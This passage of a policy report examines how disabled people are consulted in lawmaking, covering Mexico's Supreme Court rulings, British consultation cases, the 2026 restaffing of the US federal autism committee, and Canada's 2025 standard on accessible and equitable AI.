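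Accounts differ on how far the court went on 7 October. According to the transcript in SCJN's *Audiencia Pública 1* (2025), people at the later hearing heard that the justices had decided that day to abandon mandatory invalidity. The court's 2026 account mentions only a debate in which the justices were divided. Disabled people and their organizations went to the court on 13 October to demand a say, and the justices suspended the case the same day and called a hearing.

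The hearing, on whether consultation was necessary, ran from 20 to 22 October 2025. Of 306 people who applied, the court accepted 102, and 89 spoke, in person or online. They included people with physical, sensory, psychosocial and intellectual disabilities, and 52 of them represented organizations of or for disabled people. The court provided sign language interpreters, easy-to-read texts and rest breaks, and dealt with 25 individual requests, including one for a place where a guide dog could relieve itself. The court's consultation was better organized than those of many of the legislatures before it.

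According to SCJN, 83 percent of the speakers opposed the draft and four supported it. The speakers had chosen to apply, so the figures do not measure opinion among disabled Mexicans in general. The four supporters relied on a principle of Mexican law that judges should interpret rights in the way that most favors the person. They said that if a law helps disabled people, striking it down in the name of their rights contradicts that principle.

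The opponents replied that legislators have often been wrong about what helps disabled people, and that consultation exists so that third parties do not decide this alone. They also argued that legislatures would have little reason to consult if skipping the step had no consequences. Mexico City's human rights commission, the CDHCM (2025), told the court that the duty covers every state body that creates, changes or repeals rules affecting disabled people.

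Speakers also objected to waiting for disabled people to ask for a challenge, because some might fear losing benefits or services if they did, and others would never hear about the law in a format they could use. A 2022 national survey that the court cites supports them. Almost 89 percent of disabled people who had been unjustifiably denied a right had not reported it to any authority. Nearly half of those who didn't report it thought that nobody would listen or that it would be a waste of time. At the third session, recorded in SCJN's *Audiencia Pública 3* (2025), one justice wanted the court to examine consultation on its own initiative and said the hearing should help it develop a method for doing so.

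### What the new court kept

In August 2026 the court put the Michoacán case back on its list, along with one from Tamaulipas, which it decided first, on 18 August (SCJN, 2026). In the Tamaulipas case, the National Human Rights Commission had challenged a 2022 state law that required municipalities to reserve at least 3 percent of their public jobs for disabled people (ejecentral, *SCJN ordena garantizar el derecho de los discapacitados a participar*, 2026). The debate fills about 75 pages of SCJN's *Versión taquigráfica de la sesión pública ordinaria del Pleno* (2026), more than any other case that day.

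The justices confirmed that legislatures must consult disabled people before passing such laws. Press reports seem to conflict on what they did with the quota. Radio Red's *SCJN invalida cuota laboral para personas con discapacidad* reported that the justices invalidated the quota because the state congress had not consulted disabled people. Vicenteño (2026), in *SCJN matiza criterio sobre consultas a personas con discapacidad en leyes*, reported that they invalidated it in part and changed a position more than ten years old to avoid legal gaps that would hurt disabled people's access to work. The reports can both be right if the quota stays in force for a time, as the Coahuila articles did.

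The law also required disabled applicants to have a certificate of their capacity to work. The court struck this requirement down immediately, as an unjustified and discriminatory burden. This complicates the argument that judges should spare helpful laws, because the Tamaulipas congress presumably thought its job quota was helpful. A consultation might well have caught the problem four years earlier.

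The next day the justices discussed three more state laws that legislators had passed without consultation. Justice Loretta Ortiz, who is deaf, removed her cochlear implant in the courtroom while she argued for consultation. She objected to others deciding matters such as implants and forms of communication without asking the people who live with them, according to El Imparcial's *Ministra de la SCJN se quita su implante cloquear* (2026).

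Navarrete Lezama (2026), in *Corte perfila matizar consulta a personas con discapacidad*, reports that the justices are divided over laws passed without consultation. Justices Ortiz, Yasmín Esquivel, Arístides Guerrero and Giovanni Figueroa hold that consultation is a right in itself, so its absence alone invalidates a law, but they voted to keep the laws in force for 12 months while the state congresses consulted. The court's president, Hugo Aguilar, and Justices Batres, Estela Ríos and Sara Irene Herrerías accept that consultation is a human right and a treaty obligation, but deny that its absence automatically voids a law. The article does not place the ninth justice, Irving Espinosa, in either group. The constitution requires six votes to invalidate a law, so four justices can usually save one.

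Aguilar makes the best argument against automatically invalidating laws passed without consultation. If the court gives a congress 12 months to act and it does nothing, the law lapses, and the disabled people whom legislators failed to consult lose its benefits. Aguilar would have the court examine each law's content before striking it down. But judges would then have to decide what is good for disabled people, which is the kind of decision the slogan "nothing about us without us" was meant to stop. His approach would also remove most of the pressure on legislators to consult, because they could expect a well-meaning law to survive. Figueroa, who sided with the speakers at the hearing, asked his colleagues what use the exercise had been.

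That month, in the account of the hearing, the court's own human rights staff had concluded that judges can't assess a law only by whether it is "beneficial", because only disabled people know what benefits them. Their conclusions don't bind the justices. Aguilar wrote the foreword to a publication that contradicts his view.

In October 2026 the court used a different remedy. It upheld a reform of Quintana Roo's constitution that changed how parties draw up their lists of candidates for proportional representation. According to Vanguardia's *SCJN ordena a Quintana Roo garantizar participación política de personas con discapacidad* (2026), it also ordered the state congress to consult disabled people and then legislate on their political participation, before the restrictions that precede the 2030 election take effect. This avoids Aguilar's problem, since nobody loses a law they want. But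 the congress has years to comply, and no law will lapse if it delays.

The new court has kept the duty to consult but made the penalty for ignoring it much less certain. Under the old doctrine, a state legislature could predict that a disability law passed without consultation would be struck down if challenged. Now the result depends on which justices think the law is useful. More cases were pending in August, including one in which the national and state human rights commissions had both challenged a Morelos law on autistic people.

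### Britain: a duty to consult fairly, if at all

A treaty has no direct force in British courts until Parliament writes it into law, and Parliament has not done this for Article 4(3). Disabled people who want to challenge a consultation therefore rely mainly on rules that judges developed for all public consultations. Officials must consult while their proposals are still open to change, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and consider the answers conscientiously. Lawyers call these rules the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case about school closures in London. They apply when a statute requires consultation, when officials have promised it, or when officials choose to consult anyway, but they rarely force an unwilling government to start a consultation.

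The *Binder* case concerned the National Disability Strategy, which the government published in July 2021 after an online survey that drew more than 14,000 responses. Four disabled people complained that the survey had consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions about their lives and had told them almost nothing about what ministers were planning. In January 2022 the High Court agreed, holding that the government had chosen to consult and had then done so unfairly, because nobody could respond intelligently to proposals they had not seen. The court declared the strategy unlawful, and ministers paused some related policies.

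The Court of Appeal reversed this in July 2023. It held that the survey had only gathered information, and that the rules on fair consultation did not apply because the government had not asked for views on any specific proposal. This is a reasonable reading of the older cases, since almost any government questionnaire could otherwise end in court. But it has the odd result that a government owes disabled people less if it asks vague questions than if it publishes a detailed plan. Under General Comment 7, the strategy would have needed close consultation with disabled people's organizations, whatever the government called its survey.

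Ellen Clifford, a disabled campaigner, had a stronger case because the government had published proposals. In autumn 2023 it gave the public eight weeks to comment on changes to the Work Capability Assessment, the test that decides whether people on benefits are too ill or disabled to work or prepare for work. The consultation paper presented the changes mainly as a way to help people into jobs. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that this was misleading because ministers had not properly explained that saving money was an important aim, or that many claimants would lose more than £400 a month. The judge also found eight weeks too short for the people affected.

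The court decided *Clifford* under the same common-law duty of fairness as *Binder*, not under the Convention. The ruling prevented the government from relying on that consultation, but ministers could still cut the benefit after a better one. By then a Labour government had taken over the policy and the defense of the case. In March 2025 it announced a plan to abolish the assessment as part of a larger set of benefit changes. It invited comments on some of these changes but not on others, including a stricter test for the main disability benefit. The Gunning principles gave disabled people little influence over the changes on which ministers had decided not to consult.

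### What disabled people's organizations report

Lawsuits are rare, so the broadest evidence of ordinary practice comes from the International Disability Alliance, the federation whose members had sat on the treaty's Working Group. Its first global survey on participation, run in 2018 and 2019, drew answers from more than 500 representatives of disabled people's organizations in some 165 countries. The questions covered whom the organizations dealt with, on what subjects, and whether accessible meetings, documents and funding made it possible to take part. *Increasingly Consulted, but Not Yet Participating*, the 2020 report on the survey, found that officials asked for the organizations' views more often than before, but usually on a few disability topics and without the time or money that serious preparation takes. People with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities and deafblind people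 were less involved than others.

The survey covered many countries but averaged only three or four answers from each, too few to compare governments. The respondents were not a random sample either. An organization with an office and links to the Alliance was more likely to hear about the survey than an informal network of the kind Kofmel described, so the results may overstate how wide participation is. On the other hand, the Alliance campaigns for more participation, and respondents knew that complaints would help its case. Because the survey recorded what organizations thought of the process, it could not establish how often their advice changed a law.

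The treaty committee reached a similar view from its regular reviews of governments' reports. In General Comment 7 it noted progress over ten years, such as grants to disabled people's organizations and places for disabled people on monitoring bodies. It still found "an important gap" between the aims of the treaty and what governments did, and blamed this partly on the lack of meaningful consultation. Both sources are imperfect, but their agreement strengthens the finding, although neither provides much evidence about the years since 2020.

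### The Timms Review

Britain then tried something closer to joint decision-making. The stricter test announced in March 2025 applied to Personal Independence Payment, which helps about four million people with the extra costs of disability or illness. More than 120 Labour members of Parliament threatened to stop the bill containing the test. On 1 July 2025, during the debate before the first major vote, the disability minister, Stephen Timms, promised to remove the new test from the bill. Any change to the test would wait for a review he was already due to lead, which the government promised to "co-produce" with disabled people.

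That October the government named Sharon Brennan and Clenton Farquharson, who are both disabled, as co-chairs alongside Timms. A steering group made up mostly of disabled people and their representatives was to set the direction of the work and gather evidence. By the standards of General Comment 7, this was much better than the 2021 survey, because disabled people took part before the government had settled on a proposal, and they did so as members of the group instead of by answering a questionnaire. But ministers picked the co-chairs, whereas the committee would have let disabled people's organizations nominate their own. The terms of reference also required the group to stay within existing forecasts of spending on the benefit.

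The steering group had no say over the rest of the bill, which Parliament passed that summer. From April 2026, the new law roughly halved the health-related addition to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for most new claimants. The review's clearest early result was a delay to one cut, which rebel members of Parliament secured with their votes. The group was due to report in the autumn of 2026 to the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, who could accept or reject its recommendations.

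## Who gets to speak for disabled people: capture, substitution and disagreement

British ministers chose the disabled co-chairs of the Timms Review, and a government that chooses the speakers has considerable influence over what it hears. In January 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went further by filling every public seat on the main federal autism committee with new people, several of them tied to groups that campaign against vaccines. Elsewhere, officials have listened to service providers and relatives instead of disabled people, or have consulted organizations that the state founded or funded. People also disagree, without any government prompting them, about whether those who can argue a case in a meeting can represent those who can't speak at all.

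### The autism committee before 2026

The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee advises the health secretary, coordinates federal work on autism and writes a strategic plan for research. Its recommendations are not binding. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 280i–2* requires between a third and a half of the committee's members to come from outside the federal government. The secretary appoints all of these outside members, who must include at least three autistic people, three parents or guardians, and three representatives of "leading research, advocacy, and service organizations". The minimum for each group was one in 2006, when Congress wrote the committee into its present law, and rose to two in 2014 and three in 2019.

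Officials had sometimes gone well past the minimum. When the government named a new committee in July 2021, seven of its 22 public members were autistic, according to The Transmitter's *Federal autism committee names new members*. One typed instead of speaking, and another had an intellectual disability. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2021), a national organization run by autistic people, welcomed the change but wanted an autistic majority. It also complained that only about 6 percent of federal autism research money went to understanding autism across the lifespan and helping autistic people live good lives.

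### The appointments of January 2026

Kennedy did not have to dismiss anyone, because the members' terms ended in January 2025. The committee then did not meet for more than a year, although the law requires two meetings a year. Disability Scoop's *Despite Trump Administration Focus On Autism, Key Panel Remains Defunct* (2025) reports that in September the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked for nominations and promised to form a "balanced committee". On 28 January 2026, HHS announced 21 new public members and reappointed nobody. The Transmitter's *Latest iteration of U.S. federal autism committee comes under fire* (2026) quotes two former members who had hoped for a second term.

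Three of the 21 public members are autistic. Elizabeth Bonker runs a group that promotes typing for people who don't speak, Caden Larson is a college student who doesn't speak, and Daniel Keely was a high school senior. The autistic share of the public seats fell from nearly a third to a seventh. The number fell from seven to three, the legal minimum, as Sam Crane, an autistic lawyer who had served two terms, pointed out in Disability Scoop's *RFK Jr. Overhauls Federal Autism Panel*.

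HHS said the appointments would bring policy into line with "gold-standard science", and Kennedy called his choices "the most qualified experts". The department announced the appointments under a headline about the "Fight Against Autism". Ivanova Smith, a self-advocate from the previous committee, told The Transmitter that Smith supported the new autistic members but was worried by talk of curing and combating autism. Smith wanted research on "how to make my life better with this condition".

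*Kennedy advisers propose doubling US autism spending on care, family support* (Respaut, 2026) reports that about a third of the new board were parents of profoundly autistic children. Respaut had reported in April that more than a third of the appointees had promoted the disproved link between vaccines and autism. Mother Jones' *RFK's Overhauled Autism Committee Is Even Worse Than It Looks* traced several of them to Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded. Ginger Taylor, for example, had sat on its spiritual advisory committee.

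The Autism Society (2026), a large grassroots organization, accepted that HHS was following the statute when it chose the roster, and welcomed the nonspeaking members. The Autism Science Foundation, a research charity, doubted that the appointees represented "leading" organizations, since the two big private funders of autism research, Autism Speaks and the Simons Foundation, had no seat. The statute doesn't define "leading", so the secretary has broad discretion over whom to appoint.

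The selection process is better evidence of capture than any one member's opinions, because a balanced committee could well include a few people with odd ideas. Some appointees announced their selection on social media before nominations had closed, and HHS held an orientation meeting for members before it told the public who they were. Autism organizations had nominated many qualified autistic and non-autistic people, according to the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *ASAN Alarmed By New Anti-Vaccine IACC Roster* (2026), and HHS appointed none of them. If officials had already picked some members while still asking for names, the call for nominations was partly for show.

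### What the new committee did

HHS canceled the committee's first public meeting, planned for 19 March, and the members met on 28 April instead. They approved three proposals, on medical care, the danger of autistic people wandering off, and adopting the term "profound autism" for those with the highest support needs. The texts, marked "final", had appeared only days earlier, after the deadline for public comment. According to Disability Scoop's *Government Panel Recommends Adopting ‘Profound Autism’ Label* (2026), nothing indicated who had written them. Several members from federal agencies objected that this violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that governs such panels, and abstained.

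Alison Singer, the president of the Autism Science Foundation, had spent 12 years on the committee. She said working groups used to draft proposals, which members usually amended and then voted on at a later meeting. The new chair, Sylvia Fogel, a psychiatrist with an autistic child, answered her critics on social media. The Transmitter's *‘Slightly unhinged’ federal autism meeting portends unclear research priorities* quotes her as writing that families "have waited far too long" for action. That is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't explain the anonymous drafts.

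In July the committee released a 336-page draft of its strategic plan and gave the public four days to respond. Disability Scoop's *After Uproar, Feds Back Off Rushed Effort To Approve New Autism Plan* (2026) reports one complaint that people caring for someone with profound autism often can't even shower every four days. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network and the National Council on Severe Autism, usually opponents, both objected, and officials postponed the meeting until late August.

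The extra month brought in more comments than staff and members were prepared to read. The last 4,100 pages, nearly half of the total, reached members the day before the meeting. Staff said they could only pick out recurring themes, and several members relied on AI summaries. One federal member warned that the process shut out people who need longer to take in information, and cited Section 504, which disabled people occupied a federal building in 1977 to get enforced. Others suggested having software read the comments aloud. *While the IACC Strategic Plan Passed, Our Community Remains Deeply Concerned* (Allred, 2026) gives this account in a joint statement by disability, community and research organizations, published after the committee approved the plan.

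The plan differed from what critics had predicted and didn't mention vaccines. It proposed raising yearly federal spending from $390.4 million to $747.4 million, mainly for medical care, housing, aging and similar needs, and having the government estimate for the first time how many adults are autistic. Some of this is close to what the Autistic Self Advocacy Network wanted in 2021. The organizations behind the joint statement liked parts of the plan, disliked others and disagreed among themselves about the rest.

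Appointees don't always do what people expect. Reagan's choices for the National Council on the Handicapped had similarly surprised him. But appointees serve only as long as someone else wants them to. Kennedy didn't need anyone's agreement to replace Fogel as chair, and on 18 September he gave the post to John Gaitanis, the director of a federal child health institute, who has been a paid expert witness in vaccine-injury cases. *Exclusive-Kennedy names new chair for US autism advisory panel* (Aboulenein, 2026) reports that Kennedy praised Fogel's work and said that a federal official had traditionally held the post. So there is no good evidence that he was punishing her for leaving out vaccines.

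### The rival committee

On 3 March 2026 a group of scientists, advocates and policymakers announced an Independent Autism Coordinating Committee, which would recommend its own research priorities. The Transmitter's *New autism committee positions itself as science-backed alternative to government group* reports that it had 12 founders. They included five former members of the federal committee and two former directors of the National Institute of Mental Health, but only one person who identifies as autistic, according to Michigan Public (2026). Autistic people made up a smaller share of the founders than of Kennedy's panel.

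Ari Ne'eman, a co-founder of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, said of RFK, Jr.'s autism science committee and its independent rival, "I don't think either [group] can be meaningfully said to represent our community" (Scientific American, *Rival ‘shadow’ group to RFK, Jr.’s autism science committee meets in D.C*). *Autistic people don't need TWO terrible national committees* (2026), in the newsletter Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, made the same complaint more bluntly and directed much of it at Singer, who had helped organize the independent committee. At that committee's first meeting, on 19 March, the autism researcher Helen Tager-Flusberg called adding more autistic people "a no-brainer". *Independent autism research committee adds 7 members*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reported that the seven people added in May included researchers with "lived autism experience".

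The founders were mainly trying to restore scientific expertise, which they were well qualified to do, and they were right to leave out vaccine theories. But they treated the loss of scientists as urgent and left the loss of autistic members to be fixed later. Doctors and charities had usually had the same priorities.

### Who can represent people with profound disabilities

The committee's April vote on "profound autism" was part of a much longer argument. In 2021 an international commission that included self-advocates proposed the term in *The Lancet* for people with severe intellectual disability and minimal communication who need care around the clock. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, using a looser definition, estimates that 26.7 percent of autistic children qualify.

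Some of their parents argue that self-advocates can't represent them. People who can't follow a policy discussion will not join a committee or a campaigning group, so those who do join always differ from them in an important way. An autistic adult with a job may care most about discrimination at work, while someone who has seizures and injures himself needs a neurologist and a carer who stays awake at night. If the first group sets the agenda, the second may lose money and attention without anyone intending it. Fogel told Respaut that earlier strategic plans and autism research had both underrepresented people with the highest needs, and that her committee wrote its plan "to correct that inequity".

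In reply, self-advocates object partly to the label. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *ASAN Alarmed by IACC Process Without Public Input* argues that the label sorts autistic people into those "too disabled" to live in the community and those not "disabled enough" to get help. Self-advocates also point out that some of them have intellectual disabilities or don't speak, as two members of the 2021 committee showed, and that many are parents of autistic children. Dena Gassner, an autistic researcher with an autistic son, told The Transmitter that people with the highest support needs "need better everything", but objected that most autistic people, whose traits are less visible, now had hardly any representation.

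The history of People First supports the self-advocates on one point, because it showed that many people with intellectual disabilities could speak for themselves when doubters had said they couldn't. But some people will never be able to express a view on housing policy, however good their support is. The parents' argument is correct for them, and an autistic stranger who can speak doesn't obviously know more about their lives than a mother who has fed and dressed them for thirty years.

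The parents also disagree among themselves. Two of the three autistic members appointed in 2026 communicate by spelling or typing, and several of the parents promote spelling methods in which a partner holds up a board of letters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Katie Sweeney, an appointee whose adult son has begun to spell, told the panel that limiting access to the method meant "erasing identity". The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association and other expert bodies warn that the partner may unknowingly be guiding the message. Controlled tests of an older method, facilitated communication, usually found that the helpers were producing the messages.

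If spelling works as its supporters believe, many people thought to have severe intellectual disabilities can speak for themselves, and their parents no longer need to. If it doesn't, someone else is speaking in the disabled person's name, and nobody present can tell. The dispute extended to the definition the committee approved, which left out intellectual disability. Fogel said many children have no usable IQ data. Jill Escher, the president of the National Council on Severe Autism, had campaigned for the category for years but saw the omission as a nod to facilitated communication, for which she said there was no evidence.

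A fairly simple way to check who is writing is to ask the person about something the partner hasn't seen. A committee could offer this check, privately and with the member's consent, when a member's authorship is in doubt. It would be wrong to assume the result beforehand, or to treat people who type on their own as if a partner were typing for them.

The statute's separate seats for autistic people and parents are a sensible response to the wider disagreement. A parent in a parent's seat can describe what care is like and what the family needs without claiming to speak for the child. But the law sets only minimums, so a secretary who has appointed three autistic members can fill the remaining seats with parents who agree with him. HHS came close to doing that.

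### Work below the minimum wage

Relatives and service providers have had more practical influence over pay. Section 14(c) of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 lets employers certified by the Labor Department pay disabled workers less than the minimum wage, in proportion to how much they produce. Most of the employers who use it are nonprofit service providers, and most of the workers have intellectual disabilities. By 2024, about 40,000 people worked on these terms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had earlier found that about half of such workers earned less than $3.50 an hour, when the federal minimum was $7.25.

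On 4 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Labor Department proposed to stop issuing new certificates and phase out existing ones over three years. The law allows the exemption only as far as needed to protect job opportunities, and the department argued that disabled people now had enough other routes into work. It received more than 17,000 comments in about six weeks from workers, relatives, providers, disability organizations and members of Congress.

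Organizations run by disabled people, including the National Federation of the Blind and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, had campaigned for years to end the exemption. They argued that an hour of a disabled person's work is worth as much as anyone else's, and that someone who has only ever worked in a segregated workshop hasn't really chosen it. Many parents and ACCSES, an association of providers, wanted to keep the exemption. The parents described sons and daughters who had friends at the workshop, were proud of their paychecks, and would not find an employer willing to pay them $7.25 an hour. They said that without the workshop, their children would spend the day in front of the television.

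The providers had a conflict of interest. They time the workers, calculate their wages and benefit when those wages are low, and they often receive public money for supporting the workers. Families also talk to them every week. Their warning about lost jobs could still be true. The number of people paid below the minimum had already dropped from about 424,000 in 2001, but it is unclear from that figure alone how many moved to ordinary jobs and how many stopped working. Families also disagreed among themselves. The Arc, which parents had founded, supported phasing out the exemption.

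When the US Commission on Civil Rights studied the exemption, it received nearly 10,000 comments. Most defended the lower wage, and many of those came from workers' relatives. In 2020 the commission still recommended ending the exemption. A large number of comments is weak evidence of what the workers want, because a manager or a parent can file a comment much more easily than a worker with an intellectual disability can.

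The Labor Department under the Trump administration withdrew the proposal on 7 July 2025. It concluded that Congress had told it to issue certificates where they were needed and had never given it the power to end the program. That reading of the statute may be right. It also allowed the department to leave the lower wage in place without deciding whether the providers or the disabled people's organizations had spoken for the workers.

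### Organizations that governments create or pay for

A government that finds independent organizations troublesome can set up its own to represent disabled people. China founded the China Disabled Persons' Federation in 1988, under Deng Pufang, a wheelchair user and the son of the country's leader, Deng Xiaoping. Chinese law gives the Federation the role of representing disabled people's common interests. It also provides services and issues the certificates that many need to claim benefits. Deng Pufang's position probably won disabled people more attention than an outsider could have, and the Federation has offices across the country. But people who disagree with it cannot join a rival with the same legal status, and may well depend on it for a certificate.

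In 2012 the Convention's expert committee recommended that China change the law so that other organizations could represent disabled people too. General Comment 7's membership test would not fully solve the problem, because a state could recruit disabled members and put a disabled person in charge while keeping control of appointments and money.

Donor money can change an organization even when its founders were independent. Stephen Meyers, an American scholar of disability and development, studied small associations of disabled people in Nicaragua for *Civilizing Disability Society* (2019). Many members valued the associations for company, mutual help and a little income. Foreign donors wanted the associations to campaign for rights as the Convention envisages, and they paid for workshops and projects that taught the leaders how. Meyers describes associations learning to present themselves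 in the donors' terms and giving less attention to what their members had joined for.

This finding is awkward for supporters of the treaty, because the donors were promoting disabled people's rights and not a government's agenda. It comes from one country, and a rights campaign may eventually bring members more than a craft stall would. But it weakens the expert committee's suggestion that organizations protect themselves from the state by raising money abroad, since they may only be replacing dependence on the state with dependence on foreign donors.

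Having no money is worse. The coalition behind the 1977 sit-ins closed partly because its grants were cut, while the National Federation of the Blind could afford to sue over the delayed web rules in 2026. An organization with many small donors or paying members is harder to silence than one with a single large grant, though people on very low incomes can't easily build that kind of organization.

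### Which safeguards failed and which held

The minimum number of seats for autistic people kept them on the federal committee when Secretary Kennedy evidently wanted few of them, but it did nothing else. Fixed terms should have limited how many members he could replace at once, but all the terms had ended together, so he could replace everyone. Former members told The Transmitter that governments had normally kept some people on for continuity, but this was only a custom, and Kennedy ignored it.

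The courts did better in a closely related case. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and appointed new members. Medical organizations sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts found that they were likely to win because the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" and the new one was not. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) explains that the organizations could sue because Kennedy had removed them from the committee's working groups. The judge suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, which left the committee without a quorum, according to the Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026). In its appeal, the government said this froze "the architecture of the national immunization system".

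The same balance requirement applies to the autism committee. But an autism organization would probably find it harder to get a court to hear its case, because having a nominee passed over is a weaker injury than losing a place it already held. Balance also doesn't guarantee representation, since a judge could order a better mix of opinions without adding any autistic members.

Because the meetings were open, federal members put their legal objections on the record, and outsiders learned about the late documents within hours. But the members who objected could only abstain, and the public had a right to attend and comment but not to receive an answer. Under notice-and-comment rulemaking, delivering 4,100 pages on the eve of a vote would have been a serious legal problem.

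The one clear success was the delay in July, and it came from outside the committee. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network and the National Council on Severe Autism disagree about the label, research and who should speak for whom, but they agreed that four days was too short. Neither needed Kennedy's permission to object, and he could hardly dismiss them as a single faction. They won more time but didn't change how the committee weighed the comments.

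The committee's lack of power also limited the damage. David Amaral, a researcher who once served on it, said it had never had much effect on how the National Institutes of Health spent its money. Colin Killick, who directs the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, disagrees because federal agencies face pressure to follow the committee's recommendations, though they could lawfully decline. If disabled people had won the committee a veto over autism research, Kennedy would have acquired it along with the seats. The more power a seat has, the more it matters that the organizations choose who sits in it, rather than the official they are supposed to influence.

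## Disabled people's organizations in AI law and standards, 2019 to 2026

In December 2025, Canada published a national standard on AI that disabled people helped write. Under this voluntary standard, organizations should set limits on acceptable risk together with national disability organizations. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but disabled people's organizations won only part of what they wanted from it. They now advise on how to apply the Act through a forum of 174 members, in which they are a small minority. In the United States, the Access Board had only begun to study AI when President Trump revoked the order that had encouraged the work.

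### Canada's standards body

Canada's *Accessible Canada Act* (2019) covers federal departments and federally regulated industries, such as banks, airlines, broadcasters and phone companies. It created a body to write accessibility standards, which has called itself Accessibility Standards Canada since January 2020. According to its *Departmental Plan*, that body has about 21.4 million Canadian dollars to spend in 2026–27 and plans for 63 staff. By comparison, the Access Board has 23 staff.

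The Act requires the cabinet to aim for a majority of disabled people on the body's board only "as far as possible", although people often say it guarantees one. Disability organizations have no right to nominate anyone. Directors serve terms of up to four years "during pleasure", so the cabinet can remove them at any time. The Act also staggers the terms, where possible, so that no more than half end in the same year. The US autism committee lacked that protection, though the cabinet's power to dismiss directors weakens it in Canada. So far Canadian governments have kept to the aim, and the body describes its board as the first in the federal government with a disabled majority.

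The board sets strategy but doesn't draft standards. The chief executive, whom the cabinet also appoints, sets up a technical committee for each standard and must publish its members' names.

### Who wrote the AI standard

The first draft came from the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. Its director, Jutta Treviranus, then chaired the committee that produced the final text, according to the center's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. A second committee member also worked at the center, so one group of researchers had a lot of influence over where the discussion started.

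Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists 17 committee members. The agency requires at least 30 percent of a committee's experts to be disabled, or six people here. It pays disabled members for their time and provides the accommodations they need. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI* says the committee consisted "primarily" of disabled people and members of other disadvantaged groups, but it doesn't count the two groups separately, so the number of disabled members could be six or more.

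A disabled expert isn't necessarily accountable to other disabled people. Judging by the listed employers, only two members came from organizations of persons with disabilities, and both were European: Kave Noori of the European Disability Forum and Mia Ahlgren of the Swedish Disability Rights Federation. The nearest Canadian equivalent was the Neil Squire Society, a nonprofit that provides services to disabled people. The Council of Canadians with Disabilities, which had followed the treaty talks closely, had nobody on the committee. Its leaders spoke to the board on 26 November 2025, only a week before publication.

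The list sorts members into four categories, which are supposed to keep any one interest from dominating. The sorting is strange, though, and counting the members in each category gives a wrong picture of the committee's balance. Noori and Ahlgren appear under government bodies, next to a college professor. A Statistics Canada adviser appears under business. The three people under "consumer and public interest" are a private consultant, an official of the telecommunications regulator and an official of Ontario's public service.

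The public could comment on the draft from 6 March to 5 May 2025, according to Samuels in *Accessibility and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. The committee, which works by consensus, formally approved the final text. The Standards Council of Canada, which accredits the country's standards bodies, then approved it as a National Standard, and it came out on 3 December.

### What the standard requires

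The text's main idea is "statistical discrimination". An AI system that learns from data tends to work best for people who resemble the majority in that data. Disabled people differ from the average and from one another. Including them in proportion to their numbers doesn't solve this, because someone who is unlike nearly everyone else is still an outlier in a representative sample.

An annex gives the example of a company that has collected face data in a laboratory from 100,000 people, more than 90 percent of them without disabilities. The company could reasonably use the data to help flight attendants check passport photos, as long as a person can do the check instead without delay. It should not use the data to control a building's door when nobody is there to override the system.

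For this reason the standard says that organizations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative that is just as quick, cheap and convenient. A blind student could refuse exam software that tracks eye movements and ask for a human proctor. Organizations also have to count small harms that add up over many minor decisions, and they can't delay protective measures on the grounds that nobody has quantified the risk.

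The standard gives disabled people and their organizations several ways to take part:

- An organization that intends to use an AI system must announce it in its accessibility plan and notify national disability organizations, whether or not it thinks the system affects disabled people.
- Disabled people whom the system may affect must be active participants in decisions about its risks.
- Disabled people or their organizations must test the system before use, for fair pay.
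- The organization must keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers.
- National disability organizations must be involved in setting the thresholds for unacceptable risk.
- If the system stops meeting the criteria for accessibility or equity, the organization must halt it until someone fixes the problem.

The rule on thresholds would give disability organizations the most power, but it is also among the vaguest. It says the thresholds "shall be established with" them, but not who calls the meeting, whether the organizations have to agree, or what happens if they don't. If every bank and government department set its own thresholds, a few national organizations would face hundreds of negotiations. They could probably cope only if each industry negotiated one set.

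Before an organization buys an AI system, "neutral experts" must also verify that the system meets the criteria. A note in the standard defines these experts as people with no financial, personal or professional stake in the outcome. Read literally, this definition could exclude a disabled person whose benefits the system will decide. Elsewhere the Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends that disabled-led organizations lead audits of AI systems, and warns of "audit-washing", meaning audits done for appearances. The standard could have explained that the two approaches are compatible if people with a stake look for problems and someone without one certifies the result.

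The text describes processes and outcomes rather than precise specifications. The stated reason is that disabled people's needs vary so much and AI changes so fast. That is a fair reason, but the lack of precise specifications makes violations harder to prove. It is much easier to dispute whether a company's consultation was "meaningful" than whether a control is more than 48 inches from the floor, which an inspector can measure.

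### Whether anyone has to follow it

The standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada says it has no power to enforce it. The word "shall" in the standard binds only those who want to claim that they comply. The government would have to adopt the standard as a regulation to make it law. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Record of Decisions of the Board of Directors’ Regular Meeting* shows that the board voted on 27 November 2025 to support recommending adoption to the responsible minister, but the government doesn't appear to have acted on the recommendation.

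The government can make accessibility rules binding when it wants to. On 17 December, two weeks after the AI standard came out, it published regulations on digital accessibility that take effect in December 2027 and December 2028, according to MLT Aikins' *New amendments to the Accessible Canada Regulations*. They adopt a general European standard for websites, software and devices, which the AI standard also cites for its rules on usable interfaces. A bank will therefore have a legal duty to make its new web pages work for a blind customer, but no duty under the AI standard to let that customer refuse an automated loan decision.

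The Accessible Canada Act contains one binding duty that could cover AI. Regulated organizations must consult disabled people when they prepare their accessibility plans, and each plan must describe the consultation. They don't have to explain why they rejected any advice. They also only have to update their plans every three years, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

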